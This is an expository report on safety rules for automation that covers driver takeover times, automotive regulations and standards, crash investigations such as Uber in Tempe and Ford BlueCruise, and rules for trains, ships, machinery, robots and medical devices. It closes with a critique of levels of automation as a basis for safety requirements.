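The shortest takeover times often occur in the most dangerous situations. A driver who looks up to find a stopped lorry ahead may brake or swerve within a second, before checking whether the next lane is free. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which short time budgets and heavy mental workload led drivers to respond quickly but hazardously, with severe braking or steering. They therefore warn against treating a low average takeover time as a design target.

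Liang and colleagues suggest looking at the "takeover buffer", the time left after the driver's first conscious input. In a 2013 experiment at 120 km/h, drivers with a budget of 5 seconds responded after 2.10 seconds on average, and those with 7 seconds responded after 2.89:

5 − 2.10 = 2.90 seconds left
7 − 2.89 = 4.11 seconds left

The second group was slower but had 1.2 seconds more to complete the manoeuvre. Even so, the researchers found that drivers with 7 seconds had a poor grasp of the situation. Recommended time budgets in the reviewed studies range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the studies use different criteria for success. In one study, older people said they preferred 45 seconds to 15.

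A very early takeover request also carries a risk, because drivers who see nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. A message that gives the reason, such as "motorway ends in 1 km", could reduce that risk.

### What the rules require at each level

UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance at SAE Level 2 and has applied since September 2024. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged and warn a driver who looks away for more than about five seconds. If the driver ignores the escalating warnings, the car must come to a controlled stop.

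UN Regulation 157 covers conditional automation, SAE Level 3, on motorways and similar roads. It first applied in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, which a later amendment raised to 130 km/h. The driver may stop watching the road but has to respond to a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request. The car must make the demand more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre can start no earlier than ten seconds after the demand, except after a severe failure.

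At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in the ten seconds before it starts to slow, and about 160 metres more while braking at 4 m/s², the usual limit for the manoeuvre. It therefore has to detect the end of its operational design domain half a kilometre ahead. It can do that for a motorway exit but not for a tyre that falls off a lorry, so the regulation requires the system to handle sudden collision risks itself.

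Regulation 157 also requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available. The car needs at least two signs of availability from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Otherwise it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it issues a transition demand. The check is meant to establish only that the driver could respond, so someone engrossed in a film and unaware of the traffic can pass it.

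Both regulations were up for amendment in June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that roughly 90 regulations were amended that month and describes the amendments as clarifications that keep existing rules applicable to automated vehicles.

A separate UN regulation on automated driving systems will cover vehicles that need no driver. The UN's vehicle forum approved it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It isn't in force and can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July and they have six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to take about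 a month to come into force.

The new regulation requires the system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must demonstrate this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and keep monitoring their vehicles on the road. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the text relies more on these methods than on strict pass-or-fail tests. An inspector can easily check a ten-second minimum, even if ten seconds is too short for some drivers. A safety case can account for those drivers, but an authority needs much more expertise to judge whether its argument is sound. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA regards the rules as a beginning, not as definitive validation of the technology.

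| Duty | Regulation 171 | Regulation 157 | Automated driving regulation, no driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | System, under supervision | System | System |
| Watching the road | Driver | System | System |
| Avoiding a sudden hazard | Driver, with help from the car | System | System |
| Responding to a request | Driver, at once | Driver, normally within 10 seconds | Nobody |
| Stopping if nobody responds | System, after warnings | System | System, without waiting for a person |

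### Standards for the system and its AI

The UN regulations set out what an authority must approve. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives engineers guidance on designing and testing vehicles at Levels 3 and 4. It combines ISO 26262's treatment of faults with ISO 21448's treatment of performance limits, and covers the whole vehicle, including its users.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the AI inside road vehicles. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI and link each one to requirements for its data. If a network must recognise lane markings in rain, for example, they have to specify what pictures of wet roads the dataset needs. They then test the AI alone and in the vehicle, monitor it in service, and approve it again after any change. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) explains that retraining a network for a new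 task alters its behaviour, so earlier evidence about its safety no longer applies.

Developers can miss these duties if they assume that a supervised system has no safety-critical parts. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm challenge that assumption in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). In their example, a Level 2 car is on a road beside a motorway, but its AI wrongly locates it on the motorway. The car offers hands-free steering, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

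The event is rated S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The total of 6 falls below ASIL A, so ordinary quality management (QM) is enough under ISO 26262. But an AI component that needs no ASIL can still need a safety analysis, because ISO 21448 calls for further assessment whenever a hazard can cause injury and isn't generally controllable, however rare the situation is.

The argument is sound, although Abbaspour and colleagues assumed that the remaining risk was too high and did not measure it. Their rating may also be too low. They note that drivers may not know where hands-free steering is safe to use, which is a reason to choose C3. That would raise the total to 7 and the rating to ASIL A.

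The paper's requirements still depend on factors outside the AI. One requirement allows a single false location result in ten hours of driving, or one per 1,000 km at 100 km/h. The paper's example of an acceptable risk is one undesired event per million kilometres, so at most one in 1,000 false results may lead to such an event. The road conditions, the driver or another safeguard has to prevent the other 999 from doing so.

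### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel as backup. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it didn't recognize that she was crossing in front of the car.

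The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second before responding. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms had been making the car brake unnecessarily. The warning sounded with 0.2 seconds left, less than a tenth of the average takeover time.

The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had also cut the crew from two people to one, and managers rarely checked the recordings of operators. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but Uber had almost no other safeguards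 in place.

### Hands-free assistance

Six years later, two drivers using hands-free assistance made the same mistake as Uber's operator. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines their crashes, which happened in early 2024 and involved Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. In San Antonio, a Ford going about 75 mph hit a stationary car in the centre lane of a motorway and killed the stationary car's driver. In Philadelphia, a Ford going 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit two stationary cars and killed both of their drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the impact.

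The San Antonio driver had been looking mainly at the navigation screen. BlueCruise used a camera to monitor the driver's gaze and warned the driver after five continuous seconds of looking away. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance restarted the timer, so the system treated the driver as attentive. Under this rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2, spending 96% of the time looking away from the road without getting a warning.

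The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and had probably been using a phone. The NTSB found that the camera couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it.

At night and at motorway speed, the cars also relied mainly on their drivers to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle, which many owners wouldn't expect. Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control so that above 65 mph it didn't slow for vehicles its sensors had never detected moving, because signs and bridges might otherwise trigger false braking. The owner's manual didn't state this limit. Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect the current generation of automatic emergency braking, a separate system, to respond in those conditions either.

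The NTSB listed overreliance as part of the probable cause of both crashes. It asked Ford to detect repeated short distractions and NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems. NHTSA opened its own defect investigation, as WardsAuto reports, and in January 2025 moved it to a more detailed stage covering about 129,000 vehicles.

NHTSA had reached a similar conclusion about Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It found that weak controls on driver engagement, combined with what the system allowed drivers to do, had created a "critical safety gap". In more than half of the frontal crashes it could examine in detail, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before the crash. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

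Crash reports don't show which company's system is safest. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports of incidents with Level 2 systems, about 85% of the US total. Tesla's cars send crash data automatically, whereas Ford learned of one of its two crashes from a message board. The NTSB concludes that the national database is probably incomplete.

### What driver monitoring achieves

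Warnings change where people look. In 2024, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about 12,000 miles in total. Escalated warnings became much rarer after the first week because the drivers learned to respond to the initial warning. The institute cautioned that this didn't necessarily make them more attentive, since some of the improvement came from learning how the system timed its reminders.

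Even drivers who look at the road may not act. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a car on a test track for about 30 minutes while it drove almost perfectly. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then failed to avoid an object in its lane, either a stationary vehicle or a large bag. Twenty-one people (28%) drove into it while looking at it. Many had expected the car to avoid it, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits.

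The lower ASIL ratings for attentive drivers in NHTSA's lane-centring analysis assumed that at least 99% of them would avoid a crash, but on the test track 72% did. The two failures differ, because a car drifting out of its lane alerts the driver in a way that a car holding a steady course does not. Still, 72% would put the event in C3, the worst controllability class. Every driver had passed the gaze check, so eye-tracking data alone can't justify a better class.

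### Should cars skip conditional automation?

Some developers concluded early on that drivers couldn't be a reliable backup. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, let employees test a motorway system in the early 2010s and saw them put on make-up and fall asleep. It then concentrated on cars that need no driver. Ford also planned to skip Level 3 but has since changed its mind. According to a headline in Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026), it will offer its first "eyes-off" system in 2028.

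Companies that sell conditional automation, such as Mercedes-Benz, can reply that Level 2 is the greater worry, because a Level 3 car doesn't need the driver to prevent a crash. It has to avoid sudden hazards itself and stop if the driver doesn't respond. The driver also no longer has to watch a machine that hardly ever fails, which is the task the Level 2 drivers failed at.

The reply applies only to problems the car detects. If the system misses a stopped vehicle, as the Ford did, it issues no takeover request, and a driver who is reading won't notice the vehicle either. A longer takeover period wouldn't help then, so the system needs the same safety integrity as a driverless one.

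Stopping in the lane also creates the hazard that killed people in San Antonio and Philadelphia. A Level 3 car whose driver doesn't respond may end up stationary on a dark motorway, with a Level 2 car approaching whose cruise control doesn't respond to stationary vehicles at that speed. Hazard lights help only if the other driver is looking. A car that can reach the hard shoulder by itself is much safer, and one that can do so reliably is already close to Level 4.

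Conditional automation is therefore defensible if the safety analysis does not rely on the driver taking over. The journey would continue if the driver responded in time, and otherwise the vehicle would stop without crashing.

### Remote assistance

Driverless cars still need people when they get stuck. SAE International distinguishes remote driving, where a person steers or brakes from a distance, from remote assistance, where a person gives information or advice while the car drives itself. For example, a remote assistant might confirm that a car may cross a solid line to pass a fallen tree.

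A remote assistant starts out knowing even less than a driver who looks up from a phone. The assistant has to recognise the location, the traffic and the problem from camera images, and can't feel the car move. The assistant can take a minute over this if the car is waiting safely, but there isn't time in an emergency. In San Francisco in October 2023, a vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then misjudged the type of collision and, before any remote assistant could have assessed the scene, pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

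How long a car waits for help also depends on the number of assistants. Suppose one assistant serves 30 cars, each car asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute. The assistant gets 15 requests an hour and is busy for 15 minutes of every hour, so about one request in four has to wait. If all 30 cars ask at once, the last one waits 29 minutes.

Cars in the same city meet the same problems, so their requests for remote help arrive together. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat junctions without working lights as four-way stops, but some asked a remote assistant for confirmation first. The staff could not keep up with the requests, and cars stood waiting in the road. An operator that staffs for the average number of requests will have too few people when many cars need help at once.

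## How do rules for trains, ships, machines and medical devices differ?

Rules for cars have to allow for crowded roads and drivers who don't respond. A railway can fence off its track, a ship in open water usually has minutes to react, and a factory robot can often simply stop. The requirements for handing a person's work to a machine therefore differ between these sectors. Rail standards and EU rules for driverless machinery set specific duties that apply as automation increases. The code for autonomous ships does so in part, while the standards for factory robots and medical equipment leave most requirements to a risk assessment.

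### Trains

IEC 62290-1, a standard for urban railways, defines five grades of automation (GoA 0 to 4). The grade depends on which basic functions of running a train are automated. *Digital Train Control* (Erskine and Milburn, 2019) summarises these functions as driving, supervising the track, supervising passengers as they get on and off, and managing disruption.

| Grade | Driving | Watching the track | Doors and departure | Emergencies |
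|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 On-sight | Driver | Driver | Staff | Staff |
| GoA 1 Non-automated | Driver, while the system enforces speed and movement limits | Driver | Staff | Staff |
| GoA 2 Semi-automated | System | Driver | Usually staff | Staff |
| GoA 3 Driverless | System | System | Attendant or system | Attendant on board |
| GoA 4 Unattended | System | System | System | System and control-centre staff |

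Under this scale, a railway that moves from GoA 2 to GoA 3 must have something other than a driver watch the track. A companion standard, IEC 62267, sets out the safety requirements that make up for a missing driver or attendant on automated urban lines. The hazard analysis for each line still determines how reliable the new functions must be.

IEC 62267 covers only trains with a track to themselves. Operators can replace the driver's lookout with intruder detection, automated analysis of camera footage, and platform screen doors, which keep passengers off the track until a train has stopped. Staff in a control centre deal with disruption. McDermid and colleagues attribute the good safety record of systems such as the Docklands Light Railway to controlled environments of this kind. A fence keeps people, dogs and shopping trolleys off the track, so the monitoring system has much less to recognise.

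An open main line is much harder. Erskine and Milburn list trespassers, animals, fires, floods, level crossings and track workers among the things a driver has to deal with, and Britain's manual for train drivers is 948 pages long. Trains also need a long distance to stop. At 160 km/h (44 m/s), with braking at 0.7 m/s², the distance is:

44.4² ÷ (2 × 0.7) ≈ 1,400 metres

For a train to stop in time, its camera would have to recognise a fallen tree nearly a mile away, perhaps at night or around a bend. Human drivers often can't stop in time either, so it would be fair to compare the camera with real drivers.

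Rail engineers have traditionally made up for the limits of their equipment by assigning tasks to staff. For example, if a signalling system can't detect a flooded track, the driver must look out for water under the rule book. Erskine and Milburn point out that an autonomous train has no one to take on such tasks, so the system must do them all. They also report that IEC 61508 advises against using AI above SIL 1, which is a problem because many signalling functions are rated SIL 4.

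The mining company Rio Tinto runs iron ore trains at GoA 4 on an open line across a remote part of Western Australia. According to Erskine and Milburn, the project hasn't solved every problem of supervising an open track, but Australia's rail safety regulator accepted its safety case. Few people live near the line and the trains carry no passengers, so the same equipment might not be acceptable on a suburban railway.

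### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the MASS Code (for "maritime autonomous surface ships") took effect on 1 July 2026, applies only to cargo ships and is voluntary. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Until then, autonomous ships must still comply with binding treaties such as the SOLAS convention on safety at sea.

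The shipping news site gCaptain reports that the Code covers four degrees of autonomy, from a crewed ship with decision support to one that makes its own decisions. The operating rules in the adopted text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), instead use "modes of operation". A mode describes whether each function is autonomous or remotely operated, and whether anyone is on board. A ship might navigate by itself in the open sea and by remote control near a harbour, while engineers on board look after the engine throughout. For each mode, the ship's documents must identify who or what performs each function, who supervises it and where they are.

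When a ship's function becomes autonomous or remotely controlled, the corresponding requirements apply. An autonomous navigation system needs an easy-to-use override that is independent of the system it controls and takes effect immediately. The ship also needs at least one predefined fallback state, such as waiting at anchor, if it can no longer operate within its limits. The number of protective layers should be proportional to the risk, so a risk assessment, rather than the mode of operation, determines how strict the design must be. The Code suggests several methods for assessing the risk, including IEC 61508 and STPA.

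Every ship needs a human master, whatever its mode. If anyone is on board, the master must be there too. Otherwise the master can work from a remote operations centre on land. The Code adds several duties for the people in charge:

- The master approves the voyage plan, even if the navigation system wrote it.
- Remote operators hold qualifications at least equal to those for seafarers and have extra training in remote operation.
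- Only one location controls the ship at a time, and displays on the ship and on shore show which one.
- A new master or watchkeeper has enough time to understand the situation before taking responsibility.

The display of who has control guards against mode confusion. The Code is weaker on takeovers. Under it, crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from an autonomous function without risk to the task, but people who supervise reliable automation often aren't prepared. The Code calls for "ample time" and for watch duties that keep operators attentive, and it involves remote operators in testing, but it sets no maximum response time or performance standard for a takeover.

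What counts as ample time depends on where the ship is. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each close the distance at 30 knots. If they detect each other six nautical miles apart, they have 12 minutes before they meet, but if they are only half a mile apart in a narrow channel, they have one minute. An operator with one ship might cope with one minute's warning, but an operator with ten might be looking at a different ship. The Code's manning rules set no maximum number of ships per operator, although adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the approval.

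### Machinery

EU Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, says most of the technical details will come from European standards. The regulation sets different duties for autonomy and for machine learning.

The new machinery regulation's duties for autonomy apply to mobile machines such as driverless tractors. *The new machinery regulation is published*, by the European farm machinery makers' association CEMA, describes a supervisor who receives information and alerts from the machine and can stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The regulation allows these commands only if the supervisor can see the working area, directly or through cameras. A machine that needs this supervisory function can't operate while the function is inactive. The machine must also stay within a defined area, using physical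 borders or obstacle detection.

Obstacle detection has to stop the machine when someone steps in front of it, because a supervisor can't respond fast enough to be the main protection. A tractor moving at 3 m/s covers 30 metres if its supervisor takes ten seconds to respond to an alert. The supervisor's job is to deal with what happens after the machine stops, such as deciding whether it is safe to restart.

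Machine learning affects who checks the design. According to a summary by the European Parliament, an outside body must assess six categories of machinery, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Mondaq's *New machinery regulation* (2023) says the definition of a safety component now expressly includes software. The neural network that detects hands in a metal press could therefore need an outside assessment, even though a person feeds the press by hand. A driverless tractor with a conventional obstacle scanner wouldn't need one under this category.

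Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" in technical terms. The term could cover only models that keep learning after sale, or it could also cover models that learned their behaviour from training data but no longer change. Intertek argues that it reaches much further than many engineers would assume. There is a good safety argument for the broader reading, because a network trained without examples of dark gloves is dangerous whether or not it keeps learning. A manufacturer would be wise to plan for an outside assessment until the authorities settle the question.

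The manufacturer's risk assessment for machines that keep evolving has to consider how their behaviour may develop after sale. The regulation also requires machines designed for varying levels of autonomy to communicate to operators, where relevant, what they are about to do and why. This could prevent some automation surprises if the explanation is accurate and arrives before the machine moves.

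Because the 2026 omnibus made machinery a special case under the AI Act, manufacturers of presses should start with the Machinery Regulation. It also applies almost a year before the first of the Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems.

### Robots near people

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Like the machinery rules for stationary equipment, it has no scale of autonomy. It classifies the whole application, rather than the robot alone, as collaborative or not, because a light, gentle robot arm becomes dangerous when it holds a knife.

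A robot that shares its space with people can protect them by limiting the force of any contact or by keeping its distance. In the second method, the robot must stop before a person can reach it. Leaving out allowances for measurement errors and for reaching past the sensor, the minimum distance is:

person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance

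Take a person who walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop:

1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres

If an AI camera needs an extra half-second to recognise a person, the distance rises to 2.19 metres. The formula doesn't include the robot's level of automation, so a robot that plans its own movements needs the same distance as one that repeats a fixed program, if both have the same speed and stopping performance. But the path of a robot that plans its own movements is harder to predict, so the designer may have to assume the worst-case direction and speed at every moment.

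### Medical devices

IEC TR 60601-4-1, a technical report from 2017, helps manufacturers describe the autonomy of medical electrical equipment. It divides a clinical task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, much like the four-stage model of automation. Its example scale has ten steps, from full manual control to full autonomy. No step has its own list of requirements. The manufacturer uses the description to find risks and then decides how to reduce them.

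If an insulin pump only suggests a dose, for example, the manufacturer has to consider patients who accept a wrong suggestion. If the pump injects the dose by itself, the patient may be asleep when it makes an error, so it needs a limit on the total dose and an alarm loud enough to wake someone. The report sets no limits, so competent manufacturers could choose different ones.

US rules for decision support software depend on something else: whether a clinician can check the advice. Under a 2016 law, software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

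1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A program that recommends a blood pressure drug can fall outside device regulation if it shows the patient data and clinical guideline it used, along with its known limits. If it shows only the name of the drug, it is a device, even though its level of automation is the same. Software that marks tumours on mammograms is a device regardless of what explanation it provides, because it analyses images.

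The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. Software for time-critical decisions generally remains a device, because the clinician has no time to review its reasoning. Before the revision, the FDA expected exempt software to offer more than one option. It now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This lets the software do more of the selecting without added regulatory duties.

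The fourth condition in effect gives legal credit for human response. The law lets developers skip device regulation because a clinician could catch an error, without requiring them to show that clinicians do. The experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that clinicians will catch errors reliably.

### Comparison

Rail standards link duties to automation most directly, because each grade lists the functions that pass from staff to the system. The EU's rules for autonomous mobile machinery also list specific additional requirements, but they have one category instead of five grades. Under the MASS Code, an autonomous function brings in a set of requirements, and a risk assessment determines how much protection is needed. ISO 10218 and IEC TR 60601-4-1 rely only on risk assessment. The US exemption for decision support depends on whether a clinician can review the advice, which is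 only loosely related to autonomy.

| Sector | Scale used | What rises with it | Human interface | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | GoA 0 to 4 | Functions the system must perform | Attendants or control-centre staff can manage disruption | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| Ships | Modes of operation for each function | Requirements for override, fallback and remote control | Clear display of who has control, with time to understand the situation | Not before 2032, as planned |
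| Mobile machinery, EU | Autonomous or not | Supervisory function and defined working area | Alerts, a view of the area, and commands to stop, restart or move to safety | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Machine-learning safety functions, EU | Self-evolving or not | Outside assessment | Explanation of planned actions, where relevant | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Industrial robots | None | Protection according to risk | Safe distance or limited contact force | Voluntary |
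| Medical electrical equipment | Ten example steps | Nothing automatically; the manufacturer assesses the risk | Depends on the risk and usability analysis | No, guidance only |
| Clinical decision support, US | Whether a clinician can review the advice | Device regulation applies if they can't | Shows the data, reasoning and limits behind the advice | The law is binding, the FDA's guidance is not |

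## Is the level of automation a good basis for setting requirements?

The level of automation is not a good enough basis on its own for deciding how strict safety requirements should be, though it is useful for describing how tasks are divided between people and machines. The grades used on railways come closest to being sufficient. Most other scales are less specific, and researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have disagreed for years about how useful such scales are.

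### The case for levels

A level of automation specifies what the person still has to do, such as whether a driver has to watch the road. Manufacturers and regulators in different countries can use the same numbers. Onnasch and colleagues also found that human performance varies with the level of automation in at least some experiments.

David Kaber, a human factors researcher, defended levels of automation in a 2018 article. According to one of the replies, Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Kaber accepted that individual experiments had given inconsistent results, but still considered levels useful and thought designers shouldn't discard them until researchers had something better. He proposed making the levels finer. Mica Endsley, who had published a scale with Kaber in 1999, also found levels useful but wanted a model that covered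 more design factors.

Thomas Sheridan was more doubtful, although he had helped create the best-known early scale in 1978. Its ten levels range from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. In EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Sheridan argues that a science of dividing tasks between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective". He expects people to keep designing large systems mostly by experience and trial and error.

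### The case against levels

A single number doesn't show which tasks the machine performs. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 US aviation report on airlines that had written levels of automation into their cockpit policies. Several dropped the levels after trying them, because pilots select the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features independently. Four features that can each be on or off give 16 combinations. A pilot may steer by hand while the autothrottle holds the speed, or work the throttles while the autopilot steers, and neither arrangement is clearly the higher level. On Asiana flight 214, the pilot needed to know whether the autothrottle was controlling the speed, and he couldn't have learned that from a single level for the whole cockpit.

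The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the US Department of Defense to abandon levels. The board had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and called them "counter-productive" for design. It objected that a system can be at several levels at once and that the division of work between operator and machine changes during a mission. For example, a drone might take off automatically and follow a planned route while an operator controls its camera, then fly home by itself if the radio link fails.

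The board also thought that levels draw attention to the computer and away from its cooperation with the operator. It proposed replacing them with three views of a system: what people at each rank of command do, how their work changes during the mission, and what each design choice sacrifices. For example, a computer that finds the best plan for expected situations may cope badly with unexpected ones.

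That report prompted *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), which argues against treating autonomy as a single scale. According to a University of Colorado summary, one of the myths is that autonomy has only one dimension. The article distinguishes self-sufficiency, roughly how well a machine manages alone, from self-directedness, how free it is to choose what to do. A car that can handle any road but needs permission for every turn has high self-sufficiency but little self-directedness.

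Even fully autonomous machines need people to collaborate with them. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues point out in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (2018) that automation gives operators additional monitoring work. Driverless cars, for example, still need remote assistants.

The evidence that levels of automation predict performance is also weak outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the four studies in the Onnasch review whose participants weren't students. The correlation between routine performance and the degree of automation was −0.82 in one study, +1 in another and zero in the other two. Such small studies can't rule out an effect, but a designer couldn't use these results to choose a level.

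These objections count more against using levels to design systems than against using them to describe systems. SAE's scale partly avoids the problem of changing levels by rating the feature in use at a given moment. A law can reasonably use the scale to establish who has to watch the road, but the level doesn't predict how well that person will watch.

### Automation and control as separate dimensions

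Most scales assume that more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects this and puts automation and control on separate axes. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, for example, but the user chooses the picture and can touch the screen to move the focus. Shneiderman compares four ways to give a hospital patient pain relief:

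| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock prevents doses that are too frequent or too large in total | The patient squeezes a trigger, the machine works out a suitable dose, and a control centre monitors the pumps |
| Low human control | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The machine chooses doses from the time of day, activity and body sensors |

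The machine in the bottom right can't measure how much pain the patient feels, so the top right is better. Shneiderman accepts low human control for devices like airbags, which have to act before anyone could decide to use them. He also warns that excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple lock would prevent. One of his examples is the lock on an aircraft's thrust reversers, although the Warsaw crash shows that such a lock can also stop a crew from using the reversers when they should.

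The pain pump can combine high automation with high human control because they apply to different decisions. The patient decides when to ask for a dose, and the machine determines how large it can be. If the patient asks for more while a sensor shows dangerously slow breathing, either the request or the machine's limit has to override the other. The trade-off between automation and human control then returns, so a designer still has to consider each decision separately.

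People also need time to exercise control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies the model to trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader reacts, which would make the trader's authority meaningless. Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and automation. Without them, a manufacturer could claim that any machine with an off switch has high human control.

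### Does more autonomy call for stricter requirements?

An automatic lift runs all day without an operator, which puts it near the top of any scale of automation. Shneiderman writes that its doors open only at a floor and that triply redundant systems stop it from falling even if a cable breaks. These requirements are strict because a fall can kill, and they would be just as strict with an attendant on board, because the attendant could not stop the fall. Automation added requirements only for the tasks the attendant used to do, such as stopping level with the floor before opening the doors.

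A hypothetical dose adviser shows the opposite problem. Suppose a hospital's software suggests 200 doses a day, and one suggestion in 1,000 is dangerously wrong. That makes 0.2 dangerous suggestions a day. A nurse has to confirm each dose, so the software has a low level of automation. The number of dangerous doses that reach patients depends on how many the nurses catch:

nurses catch 90%: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 a day, or one every 50 days
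nurses catch 20%: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 a day, or about one every 6 days

Now suppose the hospital lets the software give doses automatically, but adds a separate limiter that blocks 99% of the dangerous ones:

0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 a day, or one every 500 days

The more autonomous version is about 80 times safer than the adviser whose suggestions nurses routinely accept. The difference comes from the limiter, which the hospital could also add to the adviser. But a rule based only on autonomy would set stricter requirements for the automatic version and might not require a limiter for the adviser.

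The rule "more autonomy, stricter requirements" is right if nothing else changes. If a nurse who catches 90% of errors is removed, something else has to catch those errors. The rule fails when human checks differ in effectiveness, or when the machines being compared differ in other ways.

### Five factors instead of one

A safety analysis could instead consider the severity of the harm, the system's authority to act, the time available to intervene, the independence of the human check, and the complexity of the environment. EASA already grades an AI system's role separately from the consequences of its failure. The usage levels in TR 5469 describe how an AI system relates to a safety function. The Defense Science Board gives response time and environmental complexity as reasons to change how people and computers divide the work.

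The scores below are illustrative and do not come from an established method. They run from 1 to 3, where 3 is the most demanding. The car is driving on a motorway with hands-free Level 2 assistance.

| Factor | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Lift | Dose adviser | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Minor injury | Death | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Authority | Only suggests | Acts, and nobody present can override it | 3 | 1 | 2 |
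| Time to intervene | Minutes or more | Seconds or less | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Human check | Person has separate information and uses it | No check, or person just accepts the output | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Environment | Closed and simple | Open and varied | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Adding up the scores would be a mistake. The lift and the car both total 13, although the car is far harder to make safe. The total is misleading because the factors affect different things. Severity determines how much risk reduction is needed overall. Authority, time and the human check determine how much of that reduction a person can provide. The environment affects how hard it is to show that the equipment provides the rest.

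A lift's passengers contribute nothing to its safety, so the equipment has to do everything, but engineers can prove that brakes and door locks work in a closed shaft. The car's driver has only seconds to react and may not be looking, and road conditions are too varied to test completely. The nurses using the dose adviser also contribute very little to safety, even though the system has little authority. This problem is the easiest to fix because there is time to check the dose. If a pharmacist calculated each dose before seeing the suggestion, and staff resolved every disagreement, the score for the human check could fall from 3 to 1.

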